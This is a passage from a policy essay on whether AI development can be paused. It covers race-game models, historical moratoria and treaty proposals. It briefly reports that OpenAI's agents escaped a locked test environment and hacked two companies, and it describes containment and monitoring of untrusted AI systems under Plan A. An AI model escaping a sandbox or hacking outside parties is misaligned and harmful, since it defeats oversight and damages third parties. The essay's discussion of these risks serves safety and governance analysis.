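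Roussel and colleagues consider only two states because so few states have the necessary chips and researchers. Limiting the model to two players is reasonable for the United States and China, but not for the companies in them, several of which are within months of the frontier. Roussel and colleagues expect restraint to be harder with more players.

### Two companies that can watch each other

Companies can also speed up, slow down and react to what their rivals do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* with two companies that each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A company's capability is the sum of its past progress, so racing for a year adds one unit. The frontier is the higher of the two capabilities.

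Meanwhile a safety threshold, the level of AI that researchers and institutions know how to handle, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both companies' profits. The *hazard*, roughly the chance of disaster per year when that chance is small, may grow as the frontier moves further above the threshold. During a pause, the hazard lasts until the threshold catches up with the frontier, because a model that is already too capable remains dangerous until then.

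A company's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both companies earn more if they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the *racing profile*, both companies go at full speed whatever happens. In the *pacing profile*, a company that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may race a little further but then waits for its rival or for safety to catch up. Once both are level at the threshold, they advance together at speed *g*. This formalises what Amodei calls pacing.

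Suppose α − β = 0.2, *g* = 0.5 and the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold. Two level companies can race, with profits growing at 20% a year, or pace, with profits growing at 10% a year and no risk. If they discount future profits at a rate *r*, racing is worth 1/(*r* + hazard − 0.2) years of today's profit, and pacing is worth 1/(*r* − 0.1). Pacing is worth more when the hazard exceeds 0.1 a year, which is the extra growth from racing. In general, the hazard has to exceed (1 − *g*)(α − β). With *r* at 0.3 and a hazard of 0.15, pacing is worth five years of today's profit and racing is worth four.

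Both companies can still end up racing, because neither can create the safe outcome alone. If the two are level and A slows down while B keeps racing, B pushes the frontier forward just as fast, so A faces the same risk and earns less. If A is ahead, it can reduce the risk somewhat by slowing to the threshold's pace, but only until B overtakes it. Meanwhile, A gives up growth at the rate (1 − *g*)α, and B's growth continues to reduce A's profits. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, slowing down is worthwhile for A only when the hazard exceeds 0.25.

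Below a hazard of 0.1, companies that are level with each other will not keep pacing. Between 0.1 and 0.25, the racing and pacing profiles are both equilibria. Above 0.25, the pacing profile is an equilibrium but the racing one is not. When the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value. The same cutoffs then apply.

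In one of the paper's examples from the middle region, a leader that slows down against a rival committed to racing receives 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races. That loss of about 1.5% is enough to keep the leader racing. If the leader expected its rival to pace after catching up, it would slow down willingly.

The companies in the low-risk region race because both earn more that way, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma either. Game theorists call this situation *deadlock*. Fernández Domingos and Han note that a single round of their experiment also had this structure, and that only the accumulated risk turned the whole race into a dilemma. Deadlock is worse than a dilemma for everyone else. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model count a disaster only as lost profit, so they may accept a level of danger the public never would, and a better way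 to trust each other would not stop them.

In this model, fiercer competition increases what companies gain from an agreement to slow down. Suppose β rises from 0.3 to 0.45, so that a rival's progress wipes out nearly all the benefit of one's own. The companies then gain little by advancing together, so the hazard at which joint pacing becomes better for them than racing falls from 0.1 to 0.025. But racing remains an equilibrium up to a hazard of 0.25, so below that level a company would still do worse by slowing down alone while its rival raced.

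Faster safety research has a clearer benefit. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 with α and β at their original values, the cutoffs fall to 0.04 and 0.1. A hazard of 0.15 would then rule out the racing profile, because staying within the safety threshold slows growth much less. But if the hazard starts at zero and grows with distance from the threshold, the racing equilibrium can persist however close *g* comes to full speed.

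Starting late also makes pacing harder. If the frontier is already above the threshold, the companies have to stop and wait, and they remain in danger until safety catches up. In the example with *r* = 0.3 and a hazard of 0.15, both companies prefer a joint pause to racing only if safety can catch up within about a year. The exact figure depends on invented numbers, but in general, the further a race has gone, the longer the pause has to be and the less the rivals want it.

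### Hidden models bring the dilemma back

The analysis so far assumes that each company immediately sees what the other is doing, so neither can build up a lead by cheating. In reality, companies use their best models internally for some time before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag *L* between developing a model and deploying it. They assume that until deployment, the model earns nothing, creates no risk and is invisible to the rival.

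If B breaks the pace in secret, it gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before A finds out. A can then race as punishment, but it will not catch up. In the middle region, pacing holds only if the detection lag is short enough. With a hazard of 0.15 and the other numbers as before, the longest tolerable lag is about 22 months. At 0.11, just above the point where joint pacing becomes worthwhile, the limit is about four months.

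Suppose the hazard is 0.11 and companies keep models hidden for six months. Both would earn more by pacing together, but each would earn even more by cheating, so joint pacing collapses. Secrecy has turned the race back into a prisoner's dilemma. Whether the race is a trust problem, as Katzke and Futerman claim, therefore depends on how quickly rivals can see and respond to a breakout, as well as on how dangerous AI is. But if the effective hazard is very high, at least (1 − *g*)α, joint pacing can survive any lag, because a company would not want to race past the threshold even in secret.

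Embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by reporting on models before release. Fudenberg and Koh find that openness about internal models helps, because it lets a company respond before its rival has gained much. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival's position can make a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose once and cannot respond.

Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, shows that faster detection can also backfire. In its model, companies can stop only once and for good, and the danger comes from making new advances, so it ends when both stop. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, they will not go beyond a certain point, because a company that stops there knows its rival will follow. If detection is slow enough, both may race until disaster. Fudenberg and Koh then let each company suspect that its rival is irrational and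 will never stop. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the companies may either stop at once or race to the end, and with high trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. At moderate trust, somewhat faster detection can make things worse because each company loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping at once becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

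### More rivals, different fears and politics at home

These models differ in almost every detail, but in all of them restraint becomes easier as the expected harm from racing grows. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) similarly finds that adding cumulative risks to a game between the United States and China could create conditions for cooperation. Most of the models also have a middle range of expected harm in which rivals would all like to stop but keep racing because they expect the others to. But the models simplify the problem, starting with the number of players.

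In the worked example with C = 300, A needed to be 43% sure that its one rival would pause. Suppose instead that A has five rivals, each with an 80% chance of pausing, and that one racer is enough to spoil the pause. If the rivals' decisions are independent, the chance that all five pause is only 33%.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study a race among many firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. If the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it joined the race,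 so it may as well try to win.

In the same model, if a company can credibly commit to going more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Subversion, by contrast, the follower takes advantage of the leader's caution. Roussel and colleagues let each state choose only between pausing and racing, whereas the firms in this model can adjust by degrees. A company considering a unilateral delay would need to know whether its rivals are more like the states or the firms, and it cannot learn that from theory.

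Real rivals also disagree about the danger. In the worked example, if A believes that C is 500 and B believes that it is 100, A will pause whatever B does and B will race whatever A does, so A's caution mainly helps B to win. If A believes instead that C is 300, it would gladly join a pause, but it expects B to race and therefore races too. Better inspections would not help in either case, because B has no wish to stop. Someone would first have to persuade B that the danger is real.

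Another difficulty is that governments do not decide as one person. Roussel and colleagues take the AI summits, safety institutes and opinion polls showing worry since 2023 as signs that states increasingly fear losing control. These are signs of concern, but they do not show that any government would give up a lead. As Roussel and colleagues acknowledge, American presidents also have to consider an election every four years, and a policy whose benefits come after the next election may lose to one whose benefits come sooner. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, impatient players are more likely to race if the hazard grows as AI moves further beyond what people can handle.

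## What did earlier temporary moratoria achieve?

Rivals have held back together before. The main naval powers largely stopped building battleships for about fifteen years after 1921. The nuclear powers stopped testing in 1958, biologists put off certain gene-splicing experiments in 1974, and the US government stopped paying for some virus research in 2014. These pauses ended in different ways, and historians disagree about how much they achieved.

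### Battleships, 1921 to 1936

After the First World War, Britain, Japan and the United States were all expanding their fleets. Congress had approved the largest naval programme in American history, as Roger Dingman recounts in a 2010 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, and Japan's parliament had voted for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. On 12 November 1921 the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the naval powers stop expanding their fleets. Three months later the three countries, along with France and Italy, signed the Washington Naval Treaty.

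The treaty text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), barred the five powers from starting new capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years from the day of Hughes's speech. There were a few exceptions, such as allowing Britain to build two and France and Italy to start some replacements from 1927. In the long run, Britain and the United States could each keep about 525,000 tons of capital ships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new ship could exceed 35,000 tons. The powers had to disarm most of their surplus ships within six months and finish scrapping them within eighteen. They also had to tell one another when they began a replacement and how big it would be, but the treaty gave nobody a right to inspect.

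Japan accepted a limit of 60% of the American tonnage partly because the Americans would have to shrink their fleet too. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan's chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that this could work in Japan's favour. He also won a freeze on new fortifications across much of the Pacific, which would have left an advancing American fleet short of bases.

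The powers then competed in cruisers. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but did not limit their number. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, describes how designers packed as much power as they could into ships just under the limit. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to limit the number of cruisers. In 1930, Britain, Japan and the United States agreed in London on totals for cruisers and other smaller ships. Article 1 of their treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, also extended the halt on new battleships to the end of 1936.

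Japan declared some of its cruisers at 10,000 tons, though they reportedly displaced about 3,000 more. It also planned to complete many ships in 1937, just after the limits were due to end. Its delegates demanded parity with Britain and the United States, did not get it, and walked out of the last conference in January 1936. The treaty expired that December.

Hall finds that the treaty itself determined the size of the battleship fleets, because it set limits well below what the powers already had. The effect of the 1930 cruiser limits is less clear. Britain and the United States stayed below them for about four years, but money was short and neither expected a war, so they might have done the same without a treaty. However, Hall also thinks that the two countries were on the brink of a cruiser race in 1929 and that the London agreement held it off.

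Dingman puts more weight on circumstances. In the 1920s, politicians believed that cutting arms spending would bring prosperity, and by the mid-1930s they believed the opposite. Even before the Washington conference, Senator William Borah was trying to stop battleship building by cutting the navy's budget, so part of the American programme might have been cancelled anyway. But budget cuts alone are very unlikely to have led three rivals to scrap warships at the same time and on an agreed schedule.

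Opinions differ even more about the consequences. The American naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison blamed the treaties for leaving Guam and the Philippines defenceless, while many Japanese concluded after the war that their country had prospered under the limits. Hall calls the 5:3 ratio between the American and Japanese fleets a disastrous mistake. It humiliated Japan, weakened the liberals who had accepted it, and did not even give the Western powers naval superiority near Japan, because of the freeze on bases.

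AI resembles the battleship race in that a few rich powers are competing and their largest facilities are hard to hide. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers the naval treaty relevant because it put numerical limits on technology that nobody had yet developed. But navies that could not build more battleships built cruisers instead, and companies under a cap on pre-training would likewise have good reason to put more effort into post-training. A freeze would also lock in the competitors' current ranking, and China might come to resent second place as Japan resented its lower tonnage limit.

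### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958 (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). Fallout from one American test contributed to the death of a crew member on a Japanese fishing boat, and people around the world began to demand a ban. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was unilaterally stopping its tests, which put pressure on the United States to follow.

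That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to detect cheating. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton (the Hiroshima bomb was about 15) and 90% of underground explosions as small as five kilotons. The day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the other two powers did the same. All three carried out some last-minute tests and then stopped, while their diplomats began to negotiate a permanent ban.

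The moratorium rested on promises, without a treaty or inspectors. Eisenhower's promise expired at the end of 1959, and he declared the United States free to resume testing, although it did not. France, which had promised nothing, tested its first nuclear bomb in February 1960. The American military pressed for new tests. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official digest of American documents, records the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Department arguing in 1961 that the moratorium delayed weapons development and endangered the country.

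The Soviet Union was the first to resume testing. It announced its decision on 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and had carried out three tests by 5 September. The speed suggests that it had prepared while the moratorium was in force. In October it exploded a 50-megaton warhead that a bomber could carry, according to the diplomatic history archive ADST (2016). A Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, later explained that the United States was ahead and that his country could not let it keep that advantage. This is close to what Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the follower races, except that some American generals wanted to race too.

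The United States and the Soviet Union tested more than 200 nuclear weapons in 1961 and 1962, nearly as many as they and Britain had exploded in the atmosphere in the six years up to 1958. Judging only by the number of tests, the moratorium may mostly have postponed them.

President Kennedy resumed underground testing within about two weeks, but American atmospheric tests began only on 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet ones. Kennedy worried about world opinion and needed British permission to use Christmas Island in the Pacific. The delay did the United States no obvious harm. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, thought the country would remain secure without any atmospheric tests. The United States had time to respond because both sides already had large arsenals that one series of tests could not make useless, but rivals in AI might have far less time.

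Negotiations on a permanent ban had meanwhile stalled over inspections. The Americans at first wanted about 20 a year on Soviet territory and later considered as few as five or six, while the Soviet Union offered two or three and finally none. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that Moscow feared inspectors would discover how much it had exaggerated its number of deliverable weapons. American experts also mistakenly believed for a time that underground tests were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had thought, which made the talks more difficult.

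The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned only the tests that each could detect without entering the others' territory. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed on 5 August 1963, bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, outer space and the oceans. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. That same month, American officials began preparing larger underground tests.

Burr and Montford call the 1963 treaty a public health success, but add that it helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making underground testing routine. France and China ignored the treaty and tested in the atmosphere for years afterwards. The moratorium's contribution to the treaty is hard to determine. It accompanied nearly three years of talks, but in Burr and Montford's account the treaty also depended on the fear caused by the Cuban missile crisis, secret messages between the leaders and Kennedy's hope of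 restraining China.

Large training runs are somewhat like atmospheric nuclear tests, which outsiders could detect, while post-training and companies' internal use of unreleased models are more like underground tests, which were harder to detect. An AI company also has reasons to fear inspectors, who might learn its methods or find out that it is further behind than it claims.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975

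In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. On 26 July 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments until an international conference had assessed the risks. The letter had no legal force and many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone complied.

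The request covered only two types of experiment: giving bacteria resistance to drugs they could not already resist, and linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). For other experiments with animal DNA, it only advised caution.

Seven months later, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. Most of the scientists agreed that the work should resume under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines in the summer of 1976, with four levels of physical protection, from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks and showers. Riskier experiments also had to use weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Congress passed no law, but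 the NIH funded most of the research and could stop funding anyone who ignored the guidelines.

Berg, who organised the pause on recombinant DNA experiments, argues in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004) that it succeeded because the scientists raised the alarm about their own work and acted before the opposing camps had hardened. After hundreds of millions of experiments, no one had documented any harm to public health. But when Berg was asked on television in March 1977 whether he would do it again, he said he did not know, according to Distillations.

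The good safety record is weak evidence that the pause protected people. If the experiments were never very dangerous, as most experts now believe, people would have been safe without it. The pause did give scientists time to write rules, and work under those rules then showed that the danger was small. Amodei makes a similar case for continuing to work with capable AI models.

Yi describes a commercial race that continued during the pause. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed much of the technique, signed Berg's letter. Stanford University applied for a patent on their work in November 1974, while the moratorium was still in force. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco broke the new guidelines during the race to clone the insulin gene. Other critics complain that the organisers kept biological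 weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the Asilomar agenda.

Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, gives local government more of the credit for what followed. In the summer of 1976, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, banned all recombinant DNA work for three months while a board that included clerical workers and physicians studied it. The board recommended safeguards beyond those of the NIH. Scheffler argues that such rules helped the biotechnology industry grow around Boston because companies and investors knew what to expect.

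Some people who work in AI also warn about their own work, including the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. But an AI company can profit from a model it keeps secret, while a biologist in 1974 had little to gain from a forbidden experiment that could not be published. AI companies also raise their own money, so no single funder can discipline them as the NIH disciplined biologists. Berg doubted that another Asilomar would work where people had strong economic interests.

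### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

In the fourth case, a single government made the decision. On 17 October 2014, after a series of safety incidents at its own laboratories, the United States paused funding for some gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give a virus new abilities. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* covered work that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more easily spread between them through the air. (SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases.) The pause bound researchers who relied on federal money, but not privately funded or foreign laboratories.

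Officials used the pause to weigh the risks and benefits and to write a procedure for deciding which projects to fund. They lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, once the procedure was ready, according to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that experts who had taken part in the discussions were pleased, though some pointed out that nobody had settled how to publish risky results responsibly.

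The three-year pause produced a review procedure, but the US Department of Health and Human Services lists only three projects that went through it, including two that the pause had delayed. Little of this research may have been dangerous enough to need review, or the criteria may have been too narrow. The argument continued, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to again suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a new policy.

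Safety incidents prompted both this pause and OpenAI's in September 2026. In both fields, people also have to judge a project by its expected results, which is hard in AI because new capabilities can appear unexpectedly.

### What made restraint last

The four pauses differed in ways that help to explain how they ended.

| Pause | Parties | Visibility of the activity | Military or commercial value | Use of the pause |
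|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1921–1936 | Five states | High, though a ship's exact tonnage was easy to understate | High military value | Saving money and negotiating limits on other ships |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–1961 | Three states | High in the atmosphere, low for small tests underground | High military value | Negotiating a permanent ban |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975 | Scientists worldwide, with no fixed number | Low until publication | Small at the time, but potentially very large | Assessing risks and preparing safety rules |
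| Gain-of-function research, 2014–2017 | One government and the researchers it funded | High for the funder, which saw the grant proposals | Little immediate commercial value | Writing a review procedure |

The longest pause, under the naval treaty, covered the most prized weapons of its day, so military value did not make restraint impossible. That pause lasted while the powers were at peace and short of money, and while Japan still had leaders willing to accept naval inferiority. The test moratorium had none of the treaty's detailed terms and lasted less than three years, although a crisis as serious as the one over Berlin might have ended a formal treaty too.

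The two scientific pauses ended more smoothly because the people who called them had a task to finish and could lift the pauses once they had rules to replace them. Their problem was also easier, since few of the biologists were trying to defeat an enemy, and waiting seven months or even three years did not threaten anyone's survival. AI combines the military stakes of the first two cases with commercial pressure far stronger than in the other two. Four cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

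### Stopping before anyone can start

Biologists are now trying to hold back from creating mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. The molecules of life come in left- and right-handed forms, and living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such an organism might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants and spread largely unchecked. The group, some of whom had been working towards mirror life themselves, asked researchers not to create it unless convincing evidence showed that it would be safe. They estimated that creating it would take at least a decade.

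The call was still voluntary in 2025, when scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss which research to rule out. Mirror-image molecules could make useful drugs, so few people want to ban them all. The harder question was whether to allow a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes its proteins, which would be useful but would also bring a complete mirror cell closer. Restraint is easier at this stage because no company sells mirror bacteria and no army depends on them. The closest equivalent in AI is probably fully automated AI research, but the leading companies have already made substantial progress toward it and expect to profit from it.

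## What have governments been asked to agree to?

To hold back AI, governments would have to stop work that companies are already doing, whereas nobody has built a mirror bacterium yet. Since 2023, campaigners, researchers and AI companies' own employees have proposed ways to do this, from a six-month pause to a worldwide ban that could last for decades. They turn to governments because, as Fauchet (2026) argues in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, companies' promises will not be enough.

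### From a six-month pause to a ban on superintelligence

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which more than 30,000 people eventually signed. The letter asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to write shared safety rules that outside experts could audit. It asked governments to impose a pause if the labs did not quickly agree to one. It also asked for lasting measures, including AI regulators, tracking of large concentrations of compute, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

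No leading lab paused, and no government forced one to. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company that July. Governments did act on some of the letter's other requests. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations), though President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In November 2023 Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety. How much the letter contributed to the order or the summit is hard to tell.

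Critics said that a pause could not work because some labs or countries would ignore it. The letter countered that society had already paused other dangerous technologies, such as human cloning and gain-of-function research. Gain-of-function research is a weak precedent because no single funder controls the AI labs. The letter also gave no way to measure whether a model was more powerful than GPT-4, so a lab that wanted to continue could have disputed whether the pause applied to it.

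In October 2025 the same institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which replaced the fixed period with two conditions. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Work on less capable AI could continue. The statement does not specify who would enforce the prohibition or decide whether the conditions had been met. The second condition would be especially hard to apply in an international agreement, because it is unclear how anyone would establish public support in a country without free elections.

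A common objection is that scientists cannot reach a consensus about a system nobody has built, so the prohibition might never end. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, replied that it only required adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers say could cause human extinction, and was not a ban in the usual sense. That is a reasonable way to assign the burden of proof, but it does not specify what evidence would be enough.

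### A treaty to halt progress

A month later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, described what such a prohibition might look like as a treaty. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. The aim is for every other country to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without global enforcement, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

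The draft prohibits any training run of more than 10^24 operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, used about three times as many, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the limit. Like the Washington Naval Treaty, the draft sets its limit below what the parties already have. People could keep using the existing models, but nobody could train them further with more than 10^23 operations. Any run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that it used only approved methods. The treaty's technical staff could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

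To enforce these limits, the coalition would need to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to place every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take two years to reach the prohibited level of training. Owners would keep their chips and could run existing models on them. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and members would generally not sell them to countries outside the treaty.

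Limits on compute alone would not be enough, because the computation needed to reach a given capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued, in just over four years a training run small enough to need no approval could match one that now takes 10^24 operations. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, training methods that could evade inspection, and better AI chips. Inspectors could interview former AI researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research, but think monitoring it is feasible because the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff.

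If one country suspects another of cheating, it first asks for an explanation, which the other must provide within five days. It can then ask the Executive Council for an inspection, and the suspect has to grant access within 24 hours of the Council's decision. If the Council finds a breach, it can order more monitoring, require the country to give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member may take "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. A member that does so must publish its reasons and stop once the threat is over, and the other members promise not to retaliate.

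The Council needs consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of a suspected secret site on its own territory. A member with credible evidence can still take protective action without the Council's permission, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. If one of the two countries hid a project, the other might therefore have few options between making a diplomatic complaint and imposing sanctions or using force on its own.

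Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all this at once, so they sketch a possible path with six stages:

1. The United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals, and they begin tracking chips.
2. They set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems and warn each other of large training runs. Other countries start to disclose information voluntarily.
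3. The two powers negotiate limits and test ways to verify them, while more countries make commitments.
4. The full treaty takes effect.
5. Its members work on making superintelligence safe.
6. They build it.

The halt could last for decades. A member may leave with a year's notice, but during that year it has to remove or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. After it left, the others could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that these barriers may fail, since sanctions did not stop North Korea from leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and building nuclear weapons.

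Scher and colleagues also admit that no government currently has the political will for their treaty. They argue that leaders would find it if they understood the danger, and that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to motivate them. Another serious objection is that a state could abuse the power to control chips and monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the current race carries a greater risk of authoritarianism, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This is a good argument against doing nothing, but it does not show that the treaty would be safer for democracy than milder rules.

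The draft may also be out of date. It mainly restricts the training of new models because, in August 2025, existing ones did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues warned that once AI could automate a substantial part of AI research, governments would also have to control how people used existing models, which would require more invasive monitoring. METR's estimate that AI assistance accounts for most of Anthropic's recent speed-up suggests that AI is close to that point or already past it.

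### A slowdown until 2040

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, does not want to stop AI progress so early. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario of what it thinks governments should do. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the United States and China had not intervened. Gan (2026) writes in *Agreements Have a Clock* that the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

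Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, explains how the agreement would work. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, find existing ones and move them to licensed data centres that both can audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of all chips. Existing companies keep training and selling models in these data centres, but under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise at the same rate. Other countries follow the same rules in return for access to the models and a share of the wealth, but have little say.

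The ceiling stops rising in the mid-2030s. The plan then puts huge numbers of expert-level AI systems to work on alignment for about five years, in data centres built to prevent them from escaping. People and other AI systems monitor them. The restart is set for 2040, but Astral Codex Ten describes that date as partly a storytelling choice and says a wait until 2100 would be acceptable if the problems proved that hard.

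The two plans differ mainly on who should solve alignment. Scher and colleagues would stop well before AI reaches expert level, because they doubt that expert-level systems would be trustworthy enough to do the research. The AI Futures Project thinks secure data centres could make even untrustworthy systems useful. It also expects any agreement to collapse eventually, perhaps because of a political crisis or a secret project on the undiscovered 1.5% of chips, so it wants to make as much progress on alignment as possible before then. But it considers a much longer halt, which it calls Plan S, a serious alternative that might even be better.

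Semafor reports that Plan A drew criticism from people who want faster AI development and do not believe that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. Kokotajlo replied that the group was "not exactly de-growthers", but that people must avoid the risks to benefit from the growth. In the plan, AI still makes the economy grow at double- or triple-digit rates during the 2030s.

A more damaging criticism came from a reader of the group's announcement, who argued that researchers could still discover and publish a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that controlling the big data centres would then achieve little. The group replied that Plan A does try to slow progress in algorithms, but that banning researchers from sharing ideas would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another reader pointed out that secrecy would not save the agreement either, because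 if both governments knew of such an algorithm, each could use it without the other finding out.

Another problem, raised by Gan, is that if compute keeps growing during the pause, a country that cheats needs less and less time to overtake the other. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months, which would multiply it about a thousandfold over Plan A's five-year pause. With Gan's illustrative numbers, the two countries would have reason to keep cooperating for 18.9 months, or 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much. Both are far short of five years, though they depend on assumptions about what each government stands to gain. A variant of Plan A would restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve. This would ease the problem Gan describes but make a breakthrough on modest hardware more likely.

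### Preparing to slow down

No government had adopted either plan by early December 2026. The employee letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July, makes a much smaller request. According to SmarterX, the letter's signatories, who by then numbered more than 1,300, ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter would not stop anything or bind anyone. Its signatories want "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece 2026).

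Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes what led up to the letter. On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies. A week later, Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta were among those who signed the letter, Fortune (2026) reported.

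On the day the letter came out, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' statements were "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories argue that AI development may soon accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Others could object that the letter asks for too little. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz argues that preparation is essential because governments and companies that wait until they need to slow down will be unable to coordinate, or will have to use much worse methods. The 1958 nuclear test moratorium gives this some support, since it followed scientists' work on detection.

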